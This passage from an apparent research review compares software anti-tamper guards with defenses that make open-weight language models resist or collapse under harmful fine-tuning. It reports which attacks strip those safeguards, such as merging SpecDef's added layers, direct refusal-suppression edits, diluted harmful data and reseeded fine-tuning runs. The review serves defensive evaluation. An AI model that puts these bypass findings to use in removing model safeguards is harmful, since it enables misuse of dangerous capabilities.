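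Jacob and colleagues propose making parts of a program share the same bytes. On some processors, instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. Similarly, the word "scare" contains "care", and changing the "c" to a "t" changes both words, to "stare" and "tare". An edit to one instruction can therefore break another that shares its bytes, even if the program runs no check. Jacob and colleagues also use the overlap to extend oblivious hashing to the instruction bytes, so their full design still contains checks.

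### Keys made from other code

A program can also use its own code as a key, which avoids the need to compare anything. In *Tamper Resistant Software by Integrity-Based Encryption*, Lee, Kim and Yoon (2004) encrypt the sensitive parts of a program with keys made by hashing other parts. The keys aren't stored anywhere. The program recalculates them each time it runs, so it gets the wrong key if someone has altered the hashed code.

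The protected words from the earlier checksum example, 5, 7 and 9, can serve as a simple key. They add up to 21. If the instruction to hide is the number 40, the developer stores 61, and the program recovers it by subtraction:

61 − (5 + 7 + 9) = 40

If a cracker changes the 7 to an 8, the program gets 39, which is a different instruction. With a real cipher, a small change to the hashed code turns the entire encrypted part into nonsense.

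Lee and colleagues use some fragments of code in more than one key. In their example, three encrypted parts depend on four fragments of readable code. The first fragment contributes to all three keys, so editing it ruins every encrypted part, while editing the second ruins only one. A cracker who sees the program fail has to work out which of these dependencies caused the failure.

This design gives an attacker more to find than oblivious hashing does. The routines that hash and decrypt the code have to stay unencrypted, and they read code as data, so Qiu and colleagues' tool can find them too. The decrypted code also has to be in memory when the processor executes it. *Code Obfuscation Techniques for Software Protection* describes a version that limits this exposure by decrypting pieces of code only when the program needs them. This is slow, so the developer can decrypt frequently used code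 in larger blocks, which is faster but less secure.

Lee and colleagues don't expect to stop someone who can watch the program run on an ordinary PC. They say any such defense can at most make the attack not worth carrying out.

### Slowing training with extreme weights

On the model side, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose SpecDef in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Unlike SEAM, it adds separate parts, in the form of new layers, but it has no detector. The protected model gives the same answers as before, but its loss has such high curvature that ordinary training steps overshoot.

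A model with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1, so for the input 1 it outputs 2. The developer multiplies the first weight by 10,000 and the second by 1/10,000. The output is still 2, because

1 × 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2

Now someone trains both versions to output 3, using the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.05.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
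| Weights before the step | 2 and 1 | 20,000 and 0.0001 |
| Gradient | −2 and −4 | −0.0002 and −40,000 |
| Weights after the step | 2.1 and 1.2 | 20,000.00001 and 2,000.0001 |
| Output after the step | 2.52 | about 40 million |

The original model's loss drops from 1 to 0.23, while the rescaled model's loss rises to about 1.6 quadrillion. Training diverges when the loss grows out of control like this.

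The rescaling has raised the curvature of the loss along the second weight from 8 to 800 million. To avoid overshooting, the holder has to reduce the learning rate by a similar factor. That would be enough in this tiny model, because the second weight can do all the learning. In a large model, the same reduced rate applies to billions of other weights, and those whose gradients haven't grown will hardly move. Computers also store only a limited number of digits, and a format with seven digits would store the new first weight as exactly 20,000, losing the update.

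A real layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a chosen number, and the new layer shrinks the same directions to compensate. The developer usually can't build this compensation into the next existing layer, because most models apply a function between layers that doesn't preserve the scaling. In their experiments, the team usually rescaled 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They report that applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes under 15 seconds, because it requires no training.

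### Why the team chose curvature

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues started from a standard result about how many steps training needs. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best method that uses only gradients, the guaranteed number is roughly

steps ≈ distance × √(2*L* / ε)

where *L* is the greatest curvature, ε is how much excess loss the attacker will accept, and "distance" is how far the weights have to move. If *L* rises by a factor of 100 million, the number of steps rises by a factor of 10,000. The loss of a real model isn't bowl-shaped, but the corresponding result for more general losses also grows with *L*. The team prove that high singular values in a weight table can force *L* up, as long as the surrounding layers don't cancel the effect.

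Judging by the formula, a developer could increase the distance instead. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues point out that a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most tasks, which is why fine-tuning is quick. Attempts to increase the distance by training a model to do worse on harmful data have not worked.

They also doubt that a developer can trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is high but every small step makes it higher. Theoretical work suggests that such points are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Finding one, if it exists, can take an impractical amount of computation, and an attacker could escape it by adding noise to the training. These objections are a reason to doubt Henderson and colleagues' description of a blocked model as one whose training gets stuck, but not their measurements.

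### How SpecDef performed

In their main test, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses that had tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology or make it harder to learn. The attacker fine-tuned each version of Llama-3.1-8B until it scored above 60% on a multiple-choice exam on the subject. They tested each defense at up to five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They applied SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10,000, to a model already treated with ELM, one of the ten earlier defenses. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed in some of these tests.

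| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended | ELM | RepNoise | TAR | ELM with SpecDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 120 | not within 510 | not within 510 | diverged |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 40 | 126 | diverged |
| 10 | 20 | 23 | 30 | 66 | diverged |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 66 | diverged |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine earlier defenses tested there kept the attacker below 60% for 510 steps. At the highest rate, all ten failed within 126 steps on average. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have thought most of them worked. With SpecDef, training diverged within about ten steps at every rate, in all three repetitions.

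The team counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It doubles when the loss rises by about 0.7, which would damage a model but not necessarily make it useless. The biology score doesn't show whether these models collapsed, because ELM had already reduced it to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The same multiplier was less reliable against harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails. At the lowest learning rate, the model reached an average harmfulness of 61.7% after about 13 steps, compared with 293 steps without SpecDef, although at least one of the three runs diverged. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain that a multiplier too small to make training diverge can speed it up by making the gradients larger. With a multiplier of one million, every run diverged and harmfulness stayed below 5%. A developer can set it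 that high because even a multiplier of one billion changed scores on standard tests by at most one percentage point.

SpecDef might seem easy to defeat with a training method that takes curvature into account. The team tried three:

- Sophia, which estimates curvature to adjust its steps, diverged in every run with a multiplier of 1,000.
- AdaHessian, which also estimates curvature, diverged in every run at 10,000.
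- Muon, which rebalances each update across directions, did best. At 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it passed 60% in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without SpecDef. At 100,000 it diverged in every run.

None of the three defeated SpecDef at a high enough multiplier, whereas the team found earlier defenses very easy to undo with such methods. The team also tried rescaling the weights and storing them with fewer digits, but both immediately made the model numerically unstable. Many people store weights with fewer digits to save memory, so the instability could also affect users who have no interest in harmful training.

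SpecDef can't distinguish harmful from harmless training, so it also prevents the holder from fine-tuning the model for harmless purposes. The team suggests a later version might tie the high curvature to particular kinds of data, but hasn't built one.

### Undoing SpecDef

An attacker can find the added layers. Each one only reverses a change to the layer beside it, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that an attacker may combine the two layers, which would strip the protection. They didn't try to disguise the added layers, because they had proved that an attacker could also overcome a better-hidden version.

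The proof applies to defenses that slow training by rewriting a model's weights while preserving its answers. It assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the functions between the layers don't amplify them or their gradients much, which the team argue is true of standard models under mild conditions. The only way to raise curvature without limit is then through the singular values of the weight tables. If the largest singular value is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to

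*M* to the power 1/*k*

by making the model about *k* times larger. With *M* at one million, a model twice as large brings it down to 1,000, and one three times as large brings it down to 100. The developer can multiply *M* by another million almost for free, but this raises the attacker's cost only in proportion to the number of digits in *M*.

In practice the overhead was higher than this example suggests, because moderately high singular values in many layers compound. The team tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers, which had already roughly doubled the model's size.

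| Multiplier | Further increase in size needed to undo SpecDef |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

For the largest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is manageable for a small model. For a model that already fills a large cluster of computers, a tenfold increase could put the attack out of reach for most people, though not for a government. But the holder doesn't need this attack if they can recognize the added layers and merge them.

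Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards, rather than for stopping a determined adversary. The theorem doesn't obviously apply to SEAM, which relies mainly on damage rather than delay.

### A model with a gate

The Unidirectional Safety Gate resembles a software guard more closely. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add this gate, a fixed component, after a model's last main layer. During training, it lets gradients from harmless examples through to the earlier layers and blocks those from harmful examples, so the earlier layers learn nothing from the harmful ones.

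The gate tells examples apart by the numbers that the model computes internally. Suppose there are only two of these numbers, and harmful text always makes the second one nearly zero. The developer gives the gate a table, *W*, that keeps the second number and discards the first. For internal numbers *v*, the gate calculates

ratio = |*vW*| / |*v*|

A harmless example with *v* = (3, 4) gives 4/5 = 0.8, and a harmful one with *v* = (5, 0.01) gives about 0.002. The gate sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is at or below a threshold. This is a yes-or-no decision, as in a simple guard, but it depends on the training data rather than on whether anyone has altered the weights.

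Huang and colleagues first tried to do without this decision. The added component multiplies *v* by a factor that depends on *W*. This factor is 4² = 16 for the harmless example and 0.01² = 0.0001 for the harmful one, so the gradient that passes back through this step is tiny for harmful text. A second component then reverses the multiplication so that the model's answers stay the same. In principle this could block harmful gradients with arithmetic alone, but they found that small leftover gradients can grow again as they pass back through the model, so they added the threshold.

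The experiments covered two models, each fine-tuned on three sets of harmful examples. Before the attack, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1% of harmful requests from one set. Afterward, it complied with 74% without the gate and 1% with it. The gate kept the compliance rate unchanged in all six combinations of model and set.

This result is less impressive than it looks. For two of the three sets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that Huang and colleagues had used to build the gate and had set its threshold to block. When every example is blocked, every gradient is zero, so the layers before the gate can't change. For the third set, BeaverTails, a threshold strict enough to block all the harmful reference examples also blocked 21% of harmless examples for one model and 31% for the other.

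The gate can also stop working when the model changes. Huang and colleagues continued training one model on harmless data unlike the calibration data. At the highest of three learning rates, the share of harmful examples the gate blocked fell from 100% to zero. The gate's table and threshold were intact, but the model's internal values had changed.

Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker won't delete, bypass, replace or retrain the gate, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who holds all the weights can attempt any of these. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the gate's second component with the layer after it, so that deleting the gate would damage the model, but they present this only as a preliminary test of feasibility. Software developers use the same remedy when they make a program depend on its guards.

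### From a separate detector to none

These designs vary in how much separate machinery they contain, from a guard with an explicit check to a model with no added parts.

| Design | Protects | What a holder could look for | What stops the altered copy or the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum guard with a comparison | Program | Code that reads other code, and a branch | The guard's response |
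| Unidirectional Safety Gate | Model | An added component with a threshold | The gate blocks the gradient |
| Checksum guard without a branch | Program | Code that reads other code | A wrong sum corrupts an address |
| Code-derived keys | Program | Hashing and decryption routines | A wrong key garbles the code |
| Oblivious hashing | Program | Scattered hash updates, and the place that uses the hash | A wrong hash |
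| SpecDef | Model | Added layers and extreme weights | The training step overshoots |
| Overlapping instructions, without added checks | Program | Code that runs from unusual starting points | The edit breaks another instruction |
| SEAM | Model | No added part | The training step damages other abilities |

The order of neighboring rows is debatable, but the two fields clearly overlap. The gate has an explicit decision step that Chang and Atallah's sample guard lacks. With overlapping instructions, the edit itself causes the damage, much as harmful training does in SEAM. This is good evidence that having a detector doesn't separate software protections from model protections.

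It is weaker evidence that designs further down the table are harder to remove. SpecDef has no detector, yet merging a few layers may be enough to remove it, while a large network of guards may take far more work. The difficulty seems to depend less on whether a protection has a separate part than on whether a holder can take the protection out and keep everything else working.

The table also omits a difference that may be one of kind. Checksum guards, code-derived keys and oblivious hashing all measure edits against a correct result that the developer fixed before release, or against a second copy of the code. SpecDef and SEAM have no such reference, and the gate's fixed threshold applies to internal numbers that change as the model trains.

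## Which changes set off the failure, and which do not

A guard compares against a fixed value, so it can react to edits that nobody predicted, whereas a model with SEAM fails only under certain kinds of change. Coverage is the share of possible changes that set off the failure. Selectivity means failing under forbidden changes while tolerating permitted ones. A program that crashed after any edit would have full coverage and no selectivity.

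### What guards cover

A guard that checks a plain sum of 1,000 bytes of code detects all 255,000 possible single-byte changes, since each byte can take 255 other values. It misses only combinations of edits that cancel out in the sum. But it reacts in the same way to a crack, a security fix and a change to an instruction that the program never uses.

Developers can control which changes set off a guard only by choosing what the guard reads. A game developer who wants players to design their own levels can guard the license check and leave the level files unguarded. Players can then make any change to the levels, including ones the developer would have wanted to forbid.

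A guard detects changes only in the bytes it reads. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji point out in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* that checksums work only for parts of a program that stay the same while it runs. If a program keeps a record in memory of whether the user has paid, that record has to be able to change, so a cracker can overwrite it without altering any checked byte.

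Wurster and colleagues also modified an operating system so that a program's guards read an intact copy of the code while the processor executed an altered one. This memory-split attack doesn't require the cracker to find any guards, and the same modified system works against other programs that use checksums. In reply, *Strengthening software self-checksumming via self-modifying code* (Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger, 2005) showed that a program can detect the split by modifying its own code as it runs. This method added less than a microsecond to each checksum, but it doesn't work against special hardware or an emulator, which is software that imitates the processor.

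### Harmless training

Many people download open models to fine-tune them, so a self-destructing model has to tolerate harmless training. SpecDef does not, because its extreme weights disrupt all training, harmful or not. SEAM is meant to disrupt only harmful training, and Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for seven harmless purposes, with and without SEAM. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, in percent.

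| Task | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Sorting news by topic | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School math problems | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Exam questions on math and logic | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Exam questions on law and politics | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The model with SEAM did better on four tasks and worse on three, by at most 3.3 points. These are fairly easy cases, though, since sorting news has little in common with answering harmful requests. In a harder test, the team fine-tuned both models on 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive, as a question about how to kill a computer process might. Afterward, the model with SEAM refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. Its general capability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. The undefended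 model refused 14% of safe requests and 90% of unsafe ones.

This suggests that harmless training doesn't set off the trap even when its subject is close to the forbidden one. But Wang and colleagues used LoRA here, and LoRA training on harmful data had also left the model with about 48% capability. The test would be more convincing with full fine-tuning, the method that makes the model collapse.

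SEAM trains the model so that the gradient from ordinary examples opposes the gradient from harmful ones, and the developer also has to choose the ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues normally used general instructions, but they repeated the experiment with 4,000 math questions. At five times the lowest learning rate, harmful training again reduced the model's general capability, to 26.3%, even though the ordinary examples covered only math. So the developer doesn't seem to need ordinary examples of every ability that the collapse should destroy.

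### Harmful data that the developer didn't use

An attacker is unlikely to train on the same harmful examples as the developer, so Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against attacks that used different ones. They gave SEAM examples from only seven of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails, then attacked the model with examples from the other seven. Scores are in percent.

| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
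|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The protection clearly extends to categories that the developer left out, though it is somewhat weaker there. At five times the lowest rate, the model kept 33.7% capability, compared with 25.8% when SEAM's training had covered all 14 categories. The weakest attack also exceeded the 10% harmfulness that the team uses as its standard for a compromised model, but its score of 11.7% is still a poor result for an attacker.

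All 14 categories come from one dataset of short questions and answers, so they have a lot in common besides being harmful. An attacker who trained on technical papers would be using data that differs more from the developer's examples than the data in this test did.

Attackers can also mix harmful examples with ordinary ones. The earlier model with two weights shows why a mixture might not set off the trap. Its harmful gradient *h* was (2, 0) and its benign gradient *b* was about (−0.5, 0.87). If one example in ten is harmful, the average gradient is

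0.1 × *h* + 0.9 × *b* ≈ (−0.25, 0.78)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is about (0.025, −0.078), and the losses change as follows:

harmful loss: 2 × 0.025 = +0.05

benign loss: −0.5 × 0.025 + 0.87 × (−0.078) ≈ −0.08

The model gets better at ordinary tasks, so it doesn't collapse. It also gets worse at giving harmful answers, because the ordinary examples undo more harmful learning than the harmful examples add. The opposed gradients may therefore protect the model from diluted attacks without making it collapse, adding to the resistance from SEAM's refusal and unlearning losses.

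Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 5% harmful data, harmfulness reached 27.5% in the undefended model and 5.5% with SEAM. With 20%, the largest share they tested, harmfulness reached 76.6% without SEAM and 9.5% with it, just within the team's 10% standard for protection. Because mixed data doesn't make the model collapse, an attacker who overcomes its resistance may end up with a model that is both harmful and capable.

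### Changes that involve no harmful training

SEAM's trap depends on how the weights change, so someone who alters them without harmful training may never set it off. The trap added almost no protection against direct edits that suppress refusals. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that such edits succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to the undefended Llama-2-7B and on 98% with SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues independently tested SEAM and TAR and found TAR more resistant. Even so, fine-tuning succeeded against TAR on 50% of requests, and direct edits succeeded on 83%.

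Casper and colleagues list changes other than direct edits that can also weaken a model's safeguards, including deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model and storing its weights with fewer digits. According to their review, researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant models against attackers who use these changes deliberately, so a developer can't say what share of possible changes a defense covers.

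### A test of 21 models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two of the attacks train the model on harmless data, six train it on harmful data, and one changes the model's internal numbers while it runs. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses.

For each model and attack, the team tried 40 settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They kept the highest score among the settings that lowered the model's result on a standard knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This is the right measure for a self-destructing model because it excludes attacks that succeed only by wrecking the model.

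All 21 models, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. One with 32 billion weights reached 0.88, and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost capability and looked only for the most harmful answers, full fine-tuning reduced the undefended Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. An aggressive attack can therefore ruin a model that nobody trained to self-destruct. A collapse is evidence that a self-destruct defense works only if an undefended model survives the same attack, as Llama-2-7B did in Wang and colleagues' main experiment.

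Two of the published defenses helped in limited ways. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under deliberate attacks the average was 0.85 with or without it. A defense like this could still help people who weaken a model's refusals by accident. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% without TAR. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

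Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. The defenses did not include SEAM, but they did include SDD, which is also meant to degrade a model under harmful training. On two of the three models, the SDD version's average score under deliberate attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The team counted only attacks that preserved capability, so their search found ways to make a model with SDD harmful without degrading it much. They used the settings recommended in each defense's original paper, and a developer who tuned SDD for a particular model might do better.

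### Whether the model knows the answer

These attacks work because the harmful knowledge is usually still in the weights, even though the model has been trained to withhold it. SEAM makes one way of reaching that knowledge riskier for an attacker but doesn't affect the others. If the model never learned the harmful knowledge, the method of attack matters much less.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build a model of this second kind. They removed text about dangerous biology before training began, as follows:

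1. Compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Search the training data for documents that contain at least two of the terms.
3. Pass those documents to a small language model trained to recognize dangerous material, and remove the ones it flags.

The strictest version omitted the third step and removed every document the search found, about 8% of the main training data. The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

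O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous topics but did about as well on tests of unrelated knowledge. They also substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those topics. The researchers put this resistance at more than ten times that of defenses that developers add after training.

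Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Filtering isn't a tamper-triggered failure, because nothing breaks when someone alters the model. Its protection depends on which topics were filtered rather than on the type of change. Suppressing a filtered model's refusals can't reveal facts it never learned, and neither can any other edit that adds no information. But filtering affects all users equally, so a vaccine researcher also gets a model that lacks the filtered knowledge.

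The method has several other limits:

- **Information from outside.** The filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In the library, this is a visitor who brings the book along.
- **Attitudes rather than facts.** Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge.
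- **Uneven results.** Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in computer security.
- **Simple tests.** The models weren't competitive with others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues measured their knowledge with exam-style questions, which don't show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

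Filtered models can also learn the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the dangerous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Rosati and colleagues found that a filtered model learned much faster after they rewrote its weights without changing its answers, which is another reason not to treat the number of steps as a fixed barrier.

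### Widening coverage with more defenses

If SEAM covers harmful training but misses direct edits, a developer can add a second defense against edits. Wang and colleagues did this by training their SEAM model on 500 more examples, with more varied refusals that gave detailed reasons. This is meant to spread the refusal over more of the response, making it harder to suppress with one edit. The success rate of the direct edit fell from 98% to 36%.

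This is a large improvement from little training, although the edit still worked on more than a third of requests. Wang and colleagues don't report how capable the combined model was or whether it still collapsed under harmful training. The additional training could have affected that collapse, because it changed the weights the trap depends on.

Kuo and colleagues tested combinations more fully, using ART, their defense against direct edits. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

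| Defense | Fine-tuning | Direct edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

TAR with ART added was the only combination with much resistance to both attacks, and two-thirds of the edits still succeeded against it. Edits succeeded more often against SEAM and ART together than against ART alone. SEAM and ART may interfere with each other, but a single comparison can't rule out chance or a difference in training.

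Adding ART raised the share of harmless requests that a smaller model refused from 0% to 11% without another defense and from 3% to 9% with SEAM, but lowered it from 13.5% to 5% with TAR. The quality of the answers changed little. TAR itself did much more damage, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score on a knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. The combination with the best coverage therefore included the defense that most reduced the model's knowledge.

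Combining filtering with circuit breaking did less harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination had only minor effects on it, and that circuit breaking stopped the filtered model from using dangerous information in its prompt. But when the attacker fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the information, all of their defenses failed, alone or in combination.

Developers can also tune a defense to the attack they expect. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a deliberately weak form of fine-tuning, and the score for harmful answers on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning often reduced the loss of capability as well. But under full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 for every defense they tuned.

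Software developers can widen coverage more predictably than model developers can. A new guard checks more bytes and reacts to almost any edit of them, whatever the cracker's method. Its main drawback is that it slows the program. A new defense for a model usually covers one more class of attack, and training it in changes the weights that the earlier defenses rely on, so the developer has to test them all again.

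## Whether the failure still occurs in longer and repeated attacks

A guard that catches an edit in the first minute will still catch it after a week. A cracker can disable the guard, but can't weaken it by running the program for longer.

A self-destructing model's protection changes as its weights change, so further training could make the failure more severe or move the weights out of the range in which the developer prepared the model to fail.

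### Six defenses under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues ran the largest test of this, applying six defenses to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning are anchoring defenses, while CTRAP and SDD aim to make the model collapse.

The attacker used LoRA to train each model on 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through them three times in 3,375 steps. The researchers ran this attack at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, which made 72 runs with a defense and 12 without.

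They evaluated the model at 21 checkpoints in each run, most of them early on. The model answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and a separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. They measured capability as the model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The increase ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model, so many of the defenses didn't delay the attack by much either.

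A rise in harmfulness alone doesn't prove that a self-destructing model has failed, because the model may also have lost its capability. But with CTRAP, Zephyr kept most of its capability. At the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. With Vaccine on Llama-2, capability increased from 0.451 to 0.537 as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

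VAA produced the two main exceptions, although it isn't designed to make a model collapse:

- On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed very low at every learning rate. The defense had already reduced the model's capability before the attack, and at the highest rate it fell further, from 0.425 to 0.378.
- On Qwen3 at the highest rate, capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is no better than guessing. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so an attacker would have done better to stop early.

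Each run used a single random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. An increase as small as 0.022 could therefore be chance, though the average of 0.372 could not. All the attacks used one dataset, and the longer runs repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones. Three passes is also limited training, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr in a longer attack.

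The choice of LoRA may have favored the attacker. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LoRA did much less damage to a model with SEAM than full fine-tuning did, and the same could be true of CTRAP and SDD. But a real attacker can also choose LoRA. The most important gap is that Zloczower and colleagues didn't test SEAM, the method with the strongest evidence of collapse.

### Longer training with SEAM

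Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B with very low learning rates and much longer training. An attacker might hope that small steps would avoid the collapse that large ones cause.

The table compares these attacks with the team's main experiment, in which every attack had 250 steps. The third column is the product of the first two and gives a rough measure of how far the training could move the weights. Harmfulness and capability are in percent.

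| Learning rate, relative to the weakest main attack | Length, relative to the main attacks | Rate × length | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 1/20 | 50 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 1/20 | 200 | 10 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 1/4 | 200 | 50 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The two attacks with a product of 2.5 had almost the same result, although one used a learning rate five times as high as the other. In all three attacks with a product of 10 or more, the model collapsed. In the main experiment, the model still worked at a product of 4 and collapsed at 5. The collapse therefore seems to depend on how much training the attacker does in total, and taking smaller steps only postpones it. Zloczower and colleagues found the opposite for most other defenses, where longer training helped the attacker.

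However, the slow attacks made the models more harmful before they collapsed. At a product of 2.5, they reached 9.7% and 9.9% harmfulness, compared with 3.1% for the short attack with the same product. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised at 10%, so both results were just under the threshold, and both models kept about 40% capability. The team reported no slow attacks with products between 2.5 and 10, so harmfulness could have passed 10% in that range before the model collapsed. An attacker could check for this by saving copies of the model during a single long run.

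The test also lacks an undefended model for comparison. If the attacks used the same 1,000 examples as the main experiment, the longest attacks went through them 200 times. That much repetition might damage any model, so SEAM may not have caused all of the damage.

These results apply only to purely harmful training data. Kuo and colleagues' attack with mostly harmless data succeeded about as often with SEAM as without it.

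### Repairing a collapsed model

An attacker could also let the model collapse and then try to repair it. Wang and colleagues took a copy of Llama-2-7B whose capability had fallen to 24.5% and trained it on 10,000 more examples, passing through the set 50 times. They tried ordinary examples, harmful examples and an equal mixture of the two.

| Training data for the repair | Harmfulness (%) | Capability (%) |
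|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 24.9 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 25.8 |

None of the attempts restored a useful amount of the original 51.6% capability, although each used at least 50 times as much computing as the attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a model from scratch, and so be impractical for most attackers.

An attacker who kept the original model file can start again from it instead of repairing the collapsed model. The attacker then loses only the computing time spent on the failed attack, however hard the damage is to undo.

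The repair test is still useful because it checks whether an attacker could train through the collapse and then revive the model with ordinary training, without restoring its refusals. The repairs failed, which suggests that this doesn't work, though the team tried only one collapsed copy and one learning rate.

### Repeating an attack with a different seed

Running the same altered program again with the same input normally produces the same checksum and the same failure. Repeating an attack on a model can produce a different result, because the attacker's training depends on random choices.

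Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters for two anchoring defenses, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the developers' own code to attack the protected models the developers had released.

RepNoise's developers always presented the training examples in the same order, so their test had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model about as harmful as the undefended one.

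TAR's developers tested whether an attacker could restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They reported that after two attacks the model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing, and that a third attack raised its score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, but a few more attempts would have broken the defense.

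The developers confirmed the problem in an update to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that a software library had been overriding the seeds they chose. In five new runs of 1,000 steps, the attacker made little progress for about 500 steps, after which the results varied from run to run. Those 500 steps are still far more than the 64 in the attacks that TAR simulates during training. TAR therefore seems to delay this attack fairly dependably, but its protection after the delay is unreliable.

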